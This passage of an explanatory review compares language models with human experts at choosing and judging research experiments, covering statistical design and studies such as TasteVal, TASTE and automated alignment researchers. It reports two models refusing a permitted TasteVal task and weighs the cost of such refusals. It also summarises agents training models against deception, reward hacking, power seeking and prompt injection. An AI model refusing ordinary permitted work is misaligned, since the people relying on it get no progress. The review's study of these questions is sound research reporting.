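Here *σ*²ₑ measures how much the experts differ in true accuracy, *σ*²꜀ how much the model's advantage varies between candidates, and *σ*²ᵣ the remaining noise. Adding candidates reduces the last two terms but not the first, so some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited candidates.

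For example, suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the average expert 60%, and the experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Suppose also that the share of experts who get a candidate right has a standard deviation of 25 points between candidates, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. The 95% margins of error are then as follows.

| | 45 candidates | 450 candidates | Unlimited candidates |
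|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | ±18 points | ±9 points | ±7 points |
| 25 experts | ±16 points | ±6 points | ±3 points |

The true margins for five experts are somewhat wider, because five people give only a rough idea of how much experts differ. With 45 candidates, recruiting 20 more experts barely narrows the margin, so the money would be better spent on more candidates. With 450 candidates, the extra experts reduce the margin by about a third.

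Wen and colleagues used a separate panel for each topic. Hillis and Schartz call this kind of arrangement a mixed split-plot design. It reduces the work for each expert, and researchers can still account for the choice of experts by treating those on each panel as a sample. The choice matters because each pair gets only five votes. If the experts were all guessing, another set of panels judging the same 45 pairs would typically score about three pairs higher or lower, a difference almost half the size of the system's lead.

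### Candidates that share a paper, an idea or an author

The calculations so far assume that each candidate provides independent evidence, but often it doesn't. A paper that compares its own method with four baselines can provide four pairs that all include that method. A model that overrates the method may get several pairs wrong together, so the four pairs contain less information than four pairs from different papers.

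Miller measured how much such clusters affect the standard error in three language-model tests. In one, which had 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, the standard error was about three times as large after he allowed for shared passages. It was 1.9 times as large in a mathematics test that repeated each question in several languages, and only 10% larger in a reading exam. The effect therefore depends on how similar the results are within a cluster, as well as on the cluster's size.

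A common approximation is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of pairs per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within clusters of the difference between the two sides' scores. Suppose a study has 310 pairs, five from each of 62 papers, and *ρ* is 0.3. The pairs then provide about as much information as 141 independent ones. The study would need about 680 pairs from 136 papers to regain its planned power. Taking one pair from each of 310 papers would work as well and require less than half as many expert judgements.

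To calculate an interval that allows for clusters, researchers can resample whole papers:

1. Draw papers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original study.
2. Include every pair from each paper drawn, and include them twice if the paper was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the gap between the model and the experts.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

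Researchers can also redraw the experts each time to account for the choice of experts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

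Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 45 pairs share a paper or an idea. Pairs can also share unpublished proposals, as in TASTE, where Baig and colleagues formed 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The cluster should be whatever the pairs share, which could be an author's whole body of work. Researchers who want to generalise to new topics should cluster by topic, but five topics are too few to estimate how much results vary between them.

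The same problem arises in medical studies. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compared models with three radiologists. It evaluated each breast separately but used methods that accounted for two breasts belonging to the same patient.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers should decide on the whole analysis, not just the model's cut-off, before they see the scores. In Wen and colleagues' study, changing only the human baseline cuts the lead from seven pairs to two.

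Researchers can commit to an analysis by registering a plan before collecting the experts' answers. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, a protocol for a study of clinicians reading X-rays, specifies the main outcome, the statistical model and the groups it will compare separately. A plan for a prioritisation study should also specify the human baseline, the metric, the clusters, the rules for excluding answers and the number of candidates. If researchers instead keep adding candidates until the result is significant, they will find false differences too often.

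The plan should also state the smallest gap worth detecting. Hillis and Schartz advise against simply using the gap from a pilot study, because the new study could then be too small to detect a smaller gap that still matters. They recommend starting from the smallest gap that matters, calculating the sample needed to detect it, and revising the plan if that sample is unaffordable. For a research group, that gap might be the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of using the model.

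### Testing several models against the same experts

The more models a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear better than the experts by chance. Suppose 15 models are exactly as good as the experts, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one model appearing significantly better would be 32%.

Holm's method corrects for this. Researchers order the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest of 15 with 0.05/15, or 0.0033. If it passes, they compare the next with 0.05/14, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison run, not just those researchers choose to report. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings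 among the reported ones.

When a study compares 15 models with the same experts, the tests aren't fully independent. If the experts happen to be weak, all 15 models will look better than they should. Fifteen wins over one panel are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, and correcting the *p*-values doesn't solve this. The researchers also have to account for the choice of experts in their analysis or test the models against a new panel.

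### "Not shown to differ" and "equal"

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model and the experts are equally good. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a review of breast-screening studies, describes one that found "no apparent distinction" between an AI system and radiologists, with a difference of 0.02 in the area under the curve (*p* = 0.33). Radiologists who used the AI system also improved by 0.02, but this result was significant (*p* = 0.002) because the study measured it more precisely. The *p*-value of 0.33 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to +0.06 for AI against radiologists, so the difference could be zero or three times the estimate.

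To show that two predictors are about equally good, researchers first decide how large a difference they would consider unimportant. The whole 95% interval for the difference must then lie within that margin on both sides of zero. To show only that the model is "not inferior", the lower end of the interval for the model's score minus the experts' must not fall below zero by more than the margin. The upper end doesn't matter, because the model may be much better.

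If Wen and colleagues had set a margin of ten points in advance, the interval of −5 to +36 would support the claim that their system is not inferior to these experts' majority vote. It wouldn't show that the system is better, or that the two are equal.

Showing that a model and experts are equally accurate takes more candidate pairs than detecting a difference of the same size. Suppose the two are equally accurate and only one of them is right on 40% of pairs. A study then needs about 420 pairs for an 80% chance that the whole interval for the difference in accuracy lies within ten percentage points of zero, and about 1,680 pairs for a margin of five points.

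## Who does better when a real experimental budget must be spent?

The best model now seems to beat the best of a few experts, at least on small AI research tasks with quick feedback. In TasteVal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' best scores with an estimated 43% of the compute they needed. The estimate is rough because TasteVal has only eight tasks and about three experts per task.

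In most of the studies so far, predictors judged each candidate once and lost nothing by choosing badly. In rTaste, for example, the agents knew that every experiment on their list would run. A researcher with a limited budget chooses an experiment, sees the result and then chooses the next one, so a bad choice leaves less time for better experiments.

Choosing experiments in rounds also tests how well a researcher interprets results. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good variants of a method, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point. The best variant will look about 1.9 points better than the average by chance. A researcher who believes this result may spend the next few rounds building on it, while one who repeats the run will probably see the gain disappear. But rounds also let someone who predicts badly at first do well by learning quickly.

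### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal in October 2026. They wrote its eight tasks from scratch and keep them unpublished so that no model can have learned the solutions in training. The tasks include choosing training data, fine-tuning language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In one sample task, which they left out of the test, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The goal is for the model to predict new text in all nine languages as well as possible.

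The expert or model under test describes an experiment in words and writes no code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment and reports the result. The agent isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. Another model rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. This set-up is meant to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from programming skill.

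Each run can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computation on a single H100, a graphics processor widely used to train AI models. Only time when the H100 is busy counts towards the 40 hours. The researcher sees each submission's score on a validation set, but the final result comes from a separate test set.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to read about their topic for 4 to 16 hours before they started. The 20 models had six runs per task.

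### How to calculate the compute multiplier

If the expert baseline takes 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run's full 40-hour budget, but only the hours the stronger run took to first reach that score.

| Which run ends higher | Compute multiplier |
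|---|---|
| The model's | 40 / hours the model took to reach the expert's final score |
| The expert's | Hours the expert took to reach the model's final score / 40 |

A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean of its results, taken first over the runs on each task and then over tasks. Multipliers of 4 on one task and ¼ on another therefore average to 1.

This rule can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in the multiplier. Suppose an expert scores 0.99 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.00. A model that reaches 1.00 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.01 gets a multiplier of 40/10 = 4. A model that finishes at 0.99 gets 10/40 = 0.25. A difference of about 2% in the models' final scores therefore produces a 16-fold difference in their multipliers. This may be one reason multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

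The rule can also count hours in which the weaker run made no progress. If an expert reaches their final score after 15 hours, the calculation still uses 40 hours. A model that takes 20 hours to reach the same score, and then exceeds it, gets a multiplier of 2 even though the expert reached that score first. The same applies when the model has the weaker run.

For the newest models, the comparison with experts is partly indirect. Once a model passes the experts' best score, scoring even higher doesn't change the result of a direct comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measured models such as Fable 5.1 against Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the results into expert units using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion factor varies up to ninefold between tasks, and they assume it stays the same at every score level.

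### What the models scored

| Predictor | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
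| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |

The last column is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above 1 on both measures. Fable 5.1 may be better than the best experts, but on these data it could also be somewhat worse.

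Opus 5.5's lead looks much larger in computing, where its multiplier is 2.30, than in final score, where it leads by 14%. The multiplier would matter most to a group that wants to reach a known level of performance with less computing, but a group that will use the whole budget anyway has more reason to care about the final score. The multiplier depends little on the exact budget, staying between 2.0 and 2.4 for any cut-off from 10 to 40 hours. Opus 5.5's result is also the highest among 20 models, so it probably includes some luck.

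Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's multiplier, and they also use that trend to forecast AI progress.

### How strong is the expert baseline?

The baseline favours the experts in one respect, because it takes their best attempt on each task but averages the model's six runs. Suppose, for illustration, that experts' efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The best of three experts would then typically be about 1.8 times as efficient as the median expert. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 against the best of three would have a multiplier of about 4.1 against the median expert, but only about 1.7 against the best of six.

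Jaffe and Sherburn didn't resample experts, so their intervals don't show how the result would change with more experts or stronger ones. Each task had its own experts, so resampling the tasks captures some of the chance variation in which experts attempted which task, but only roughly, because there were eight tasks. They report large variance in human performance, which makes it more important to recruit several experts per task.

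The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal can't show whether Opus 5.5 alone would beat an expert who uses it.

Models could generate any number of tokens within the time limit, and this thinking didn't count as compute. Extra thinking may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. On six tasks, this multiplied its efficiency by 1.38, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. It also raised the cost by 53%.

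But experts could also think without using up GPU hours. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 including the GPU, so counting all costs would make the model look better. The median model run took 48 hours, and the median expert worked for 67.

Some experts may have lost time learning to use the system. The monitor rejected 5.6 of the baseline experts' proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions were too vague. The rejection rate across all expert runs was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10. A rejected proposal used no GPU time, so this probably had only a small effect on the multiplier, but a practice task would have removed the doubt.

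### When a model refuses the task

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. They scored every model and the experts on only the other seven tasks, so the missing task didn't distort that comparison. On those seven tasks, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.25 (1.16 to 4.29) and Fable 5.1 had 1.68 (0.76 to 3.81).

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but a group that hands over a project and gets a refusal has made no progress. If the refused task counted as 0.03, which is GPT-4's overall multiplier, Opus 5.5's average over eight tasks would fall to about 1.3, and the lower end of its interval would probably be below 1. A study of whether to hand projects over to a model should report the average both with and without refusals.

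### Quick feedback and small problems

TasteVal's tasks suit anyone who learns by trial and error, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and is fairly consistent, and the validation set closely resembles the test set. Researchers working on a new problem often have to invent their own measure of progress first, and that measure may be misleading.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much feedback matters by hiding the scoring method and the validation set on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt these versions, and they would probably have done worse too, so we don't know who would be ahead when feedback is poor.

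Experts were better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It could still do well overall because TasteVal's scoring has little noise, but skipping these repeats would do more harm in noisier research.

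Both sides relied on known methods rather than original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no components that were new to the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance, so it doesn't test whether experts or models are better at finding problems worth solving.

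*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also gives reason for caution. It examined public records of progress on several optimisation problems, including nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, where the goal is to train a small language model and a small image classifier, respectively, as quickly as possible. Language models contributed to both records, but progress on neither had clearly sped up by August 2026. METR finds this puzzling because models had already done well on individual optimisation problems. The analysis predates Opus 5.5, and public records may miss work inside companies, but it suggests that success on small, well-defined tasks may not lead directly to faster progress in a field.

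### Meta's research preference models

TasteVal has a human baseline but no baseline for spending the 40 hours without any judgement. Foster and colleagues, mostly at Meta, provided that kind of baseline in August 2026, although they tested no people. They also estimated what an agent could achieve if it could run every candidate.

Their agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine-learning tasks, and they repeated each task ten times. At each step, a "research preference model" picked which of the agent's 15 candidate programs to run. This was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with a carefully designed prompt, not a trained model in the sense used here. The same model also wrote the candidates.

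One version chose by reasoning about the code and the results so far. The other first ran short pilot experiments, limited to about five minutes per comparison, and their running time counted towards the 24 hours. In the next table, a score of 0 is the worst result any agent achieved on a task and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose | Score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
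| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| By reasoning only | 0.711 | 42% |
| With pilot runs | 0.729 | 70% |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best validation score | 0.748 | 100% |

The last column is the gain over random choice divided by the gain from running everything. For pilot runs, this is

(0.729 − 0.684) / (0.748 − 0.684) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 70%

These shares are more informative than the scores. Running every candidate would have raised the score from 0.684 to only 0.748, so an increase to 0.729 is most of the possible gain. The shares are rough, though, because a small error in any score would change them a lot.

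An agent could not reach 0.748 by running all 15 candidates within the same budget, because Foster and colleagues counted only the winning candidate's time. Nor is 0.748 a strict upper limit, since running everything finds the candidate with the best immediate score, but a weaker one may lead to better candidates later. A predictor that could foresee this might capture more than 100% of the possible gain. Choosing by the hidden test score at each step gave 0.759, and against that standard the two versions captured 36% and 60% of the possible gain.

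Selection also saved time. The reasoning version reached the random agent's final score after 14.9 hours and the pilot version after 15.5, so the random agent needed about 1.6 times as much computing as either. This ratio resembles a compute multiplier, but with random choice as the baseline instead of an expert. The pilot runs slowed the agent at first, so a group with a smaller budget might do better with reasoning alone.

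The benefit in any single run is much less certain, and a group that runs one search could easily see no gain. Foster and colleagues estimated the chance that a random run with selection beats a random run without it on the same task, where 50% means no benefit. The estimate was 59% for both versions, and the lower ends of the 95% intervals were only just above 50%.

### Does pairwise accuracy predict gains under a budget?

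Foster and colleagues also tested their models offline, on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches. GPT-5 picked the better program in 64.7% of pairs by reasoning alone. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% with five-minute pilot runs and to 84.0% with four hours.

In the full searches, higher pairwise accuracy went with a higher final score, but it was hard to predict from the accuracy how much the score would improve. Pilot runs raised pairwise accuracy by almost 14 points but the final score by only 0.018. They did not change the chance of beating a random-choice run and slightly increased the time needed to match it.

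Pairwise accuracy affects how often the best candidate wins. In a knockout tournament of 15, the best candidate usually has to win four comparisons. If every comparison were as accurate as in the offline test and errors were independent, the best candidate would win about 18% of tournaments with reasoning alone and 39% with pilot runs. Picking at random would find it about 7% of the time.

However, a search doesn't always need the best candidate. Picking the second best does little harm if it is nearly as good, while picking a program that fails wastes a whole step. Pairwise accuracy counts each as one mistake. It also leaves out the time spent making the choice, which is why Foster and colleagues limited pilot runs to five minutes in the full searches even though longer ones were more accurate.

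The two tests also used different tasks and models. GPT-5 judged the offline pairs, which came from image, video and audio tasks, whereas the full searches used a different model on text and tabular tasks. In the full searches, the agent also skipped the pilot runs when fixing bugs and chose at random instead. We therefore can't tell how much of the weak relationship between accuracy and gains comes from the metric itself. Foster and colleagues base their main claims on the full searches.

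A better offline measure is the selection advantage, the chosen candidate's score minus the average score of all 15, because it reflects the size of each mistake. Across individual search runs, its correlation with the final score was 0.55, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation. Some of this correlation comes from pooling runs that used different selection methods, and it would be useful to know how strong it is within each method.

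Results from earlier rounds seem to help models choose. Accuracy rose as Foster and colleagues showed the model more of the previous programs and their scores. Models were right 65.1% of the time when their reasoning cited no earlier scores and 81.2% when it cited at least five. Using the evidence may not explain the whole difference, because pairs with more relevant history may have been easier. Once every candidate had a validation score, reading the code no longer helped. A model that picked the final program did worse than a rule that took the highest validation score.

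### Adding experts to Meta's test

The study by Foster and colleagues shows that a model can choose better than chance, but it doesn't show whether a model can choose better than an expert. An expert might capture 30% of the possible gain or 90%. A fair comparison would give experts the same 15 programs, the same earlier results and the same option to run pilots.

Having experts choose at every step of every search would be expensive. If each search had 100 steps and an expert spent 20 minutes on each step, the 200 searches would take about 6,700 hours and cost roughly $800,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for expert time.

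A cheaper study could use choices from past searches. Foster and colleagues scored all 15 candidates at each step to calculate the selection advantage, so the labels already exist. Five experts could each judge 300 sets of candidates, which would take 500 hours in total and cost about $60,000. Researchers could then compare the experts' selection advantage with the model's on the same sets.

This wouldn't test how well experts learn from the results of their own choices. A smaller live study could test this on a few tasks, with experts and the model starting from the same programs and spending the same GPU budget. It should include several runs with random choices, because results vary so much between runs that an expert could beat a single random run by luck.

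## How do models compare with experts on AI safety research?

Models do worse than experts at predicting which AI safety proposals other experts prefer, but they have found better fixes for measurable safety problems than experts proposed. Both results come from studies in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in August 2026, and each study's design favoured the side that did better. In TASTE, the best model matched an expert's preference on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. In the second study, teams of AI agents beat the best human idea on all seven safety problems that both sides attempted.

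### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have motivated these proposals, and the team discarded the poor questions and added some of its own. For each of the final 45 questions, Opus 4.6 wrote about 80 new proposals. Model graders and a Claude agent cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

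Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. Next, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo work and four for discussion.

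Each label comes from one researcher's final scores for two proposals, and the proposal with the higher score is labelled as better. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher had strong confidence on both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten pairs. The final test has 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 pairs and different questions in the other 74.

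Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels in TASTE, one 38 and the other 27. A model that scores well has therefore mostly predicted the taste of these two people, although other researchers' scores provide a check on their labels.

### Where the 77% for experts comes from

To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues needed scores from researchers who hadn't influenced the label. Four researchers rated each question and talked in two pairs, so the two who weren't in the labeller's pair were independent of the labeller. When two proposals came from different questions, often no independent researcher had scored both. The team therefore drew one independent score for each proposal, possibly from different people, and checked whether the labeller's preferred proposal had the higher score.

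For example, suppose the labeller gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. If one independent researcher gave A a 3 and another gave B a 2, that counts as agreement because A again scored higher. Ties don't count. Seven pairs produced only ties, and agreement on the other 85 was 77%.

Baig and colleagues think this slightly underestimates experts, because two people may use the five-point scale differently. Agreement rose to 83% when they used only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, but that left just 50 of the 92 pairs. The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removed. Removing them at random gave estimates between 70% and 82%.

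### What discussion and confidence added

Researchers initially agreed with each other little more often than chance. The next table shows their agreement on proposals that answered the same question.

| Scores compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Any confidence, before discussion | 53% |
| Any confidence, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
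| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only when researchers were still strongly confident afterwards. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging doesn't. The 83% comes from only 18 comparisons, but for proposals from different questions, requiring a two-point gap also raised agreement, from 64% to 79%.

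Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Ten minutes of discussion is unlikely to settle these disagreements.

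Because of the filters, the 77% measures only how often experts agreed when one of them was sure and saw a large difference. Four researchers each judged three pairs for each of 45 questions, which makes about 540 judgements of proposals that answered the same question. Only 19 of these, or 3.5%, passed the confidence and score-gap filters. On more typical pairs, the experts agreed about half the time, so there was hardly any expert consensus for a model to match.

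Filtering is reasonable, because a label that other experts reject half the time can't measure much. But the 77% comes from the same scores that showed which filters worked. If the team chose its filters after seeing those scores, the 77% is somewhat too high.

### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, giving them the same written criteria that the researchers received. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the two proposals and over prompts with and without the original questions.

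| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts (estimate, 85 pairs) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (lowest) | 41% |

Fable 5's score of 60% is weak evidence of any skill by itself, because the best of 19 people guessing at random on 92 pairs would, on average, also score about 60%. Its improvement from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think is better evidence, especially since it improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

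The other models' scores changed a lot with the prompt. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict the researcher's choice but 62% when asked for its own opinion. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier ratings raised Kimi K3's score to 66% and lowered Opus 5's to 41%. With so few pairs, some of these changes are probably noise.

The experts' lead over Fable 5 is about 17 points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 31 points, but many pairs share a proposal, so the true interval is wider. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those 40 pairs, the experts scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The totals imply that on the 40 pairs the experts scored roughly 87% and Fable 5 about 58%, so much of the experts' lead comes from their agreement about four proposals.

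Bad labels explain little of the models' difficulty. A majority of the independent researchers agreed with the label on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs and 56% of the 16, so it missed more than a third of the pairs where most researchers agreed with the label.

A more likely explanation is how Baig and colleagues selected the proposals. Model graders had already picked the best of every four, which probably removed many of the weaknesses that models can detect. The remaining differences were ones the graders had missed or couldn't judge. TASTE is therefore a good test of whether experts can improve on a model's shortlist, but models might do better on proposals that no model had screened.

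### Order, seed questions and novelty

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed Fable 5's stated probability by about 4 percentage points on average, and another model's by 25. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), even though Baig and colleagues averaged the results from both orders.

TASTE-Bench, a similarly named benchmark in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), gives a model credit only if it answers correctly with the options in both orders, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score on it, 59.7%. That isn't comparable with the model's 48% on TASTE, because TASTE-Bench uses this stricter rule and covers different research and engineering choices.

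The seed question caused a larger problem. Under the criteria, researchers and models were supposed to judge the proposals on their merits, not on how well they answered the question. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of models' explanations still relied mainly on fit to that question, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different questions. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it matched the label on 69% of the pairs from different questions but only 31% of the pairs that shared one. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on the shared-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. That is only about three of the 18 pairs, but a group can easily hide the question too.

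Models also seem to value novelty less than the experts do. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the experts' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated with the experts' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own.

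For comparison, 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 with the labels. Picking the proposal a model rates as more novel might therefore work better than asking the model to choose. This rule comes from the same 92 pairs, so it needs testing on new ones. It would also predict only which proposals experts prefer, and experts may overrate novelty.

### Do models trail experts, or pairs of experts after discussion?

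Readers objected online that the researchers could talk to each other and revise their scores, while the models couldn't. One of TASTE's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. He had left out this qualification because each person in a pair spent less than an hour per label. He also argued that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted debate. Another reader suggested that both the researchers and the models could do better, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web.

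The first objection is right about the wording. Before discussion, researchers with strong confidence and a two-point gap agreed only 59% of the time on proposals from different questions, and 46% on proposals from the same one. Those rates are no better than the best models' scores on TASTE. They don't prove that solo researchers would do as badly on TASTE, because the labels they were compared against were also made before discussion. Baig and colleagues could test this by comparing the independent researchers' first scores with the final labels. Until someone does, the evidence shows only that models trail researchers who have discussed a proposal.

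A small blind trial also shows how hard quick review can be. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellows. The selectors weren't told that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal came last and the other 37th out of 74. The team had picked the two from 40, so the 37th place partly reflects human selection, and two proposals are too few to show how good the model's ideas usually are.

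### Automated researchers against 28 people

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored ideas by running them. They studied ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and assigned a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. Each team had up to 48 hours and typically tried about 150 methods.

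For each safety benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raises a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore gets 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but this check was coarse. For all ten failures, the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

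The human baseline was 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and contributed 30 ideas covering seven failures. They could use AI to find papers and write up an idea, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model three times.

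| Failure | Human ideas | Agents' best score | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 96% | 0.0 |

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, and some of their final leads were large. The best human idea scored 10% on jailbreaks and 12% on sycophancy. On social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

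### Why this isn't a direct comparison

Chen and colleagues say the result shouldn't be treated as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is too high, being the best of about 150 noisy measurements. They see the study as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

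The difference in attempts matters a great deal under this scoring rule, because an agent that sees a zero can find out which benchmark failed and fix the method, while a researcher whose idea fails on one benchmark is left with a zero. At a steady pace, a team would have tried at least 20 methods in 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas stayed ahead for 14.5 hours, so people's first ideas may have been at least as good as the agents' early ones. A fairer test of ideas would compare each set of human ideas with the same number of first attempts by agents.

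The best ideas for reducing deception also suggest that repeated testing was the agents' main advantage. The best human idea and the agents' best method both relied on training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. They differed mainly in details, which are easier to get right with feedback.

However, starting from human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea made the early methods more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. So if researchers can test ideas this easily, an expert's choice of where to start may matter little.

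The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model use. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the graphics processors. A researcher earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea.

It is less clear how much safer the agents' extra points made the models. In automated conversations designed to provoke deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 (lower is safer). A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered the score to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore added little or no safety on deception, and the pattern for prompt injection was similar.

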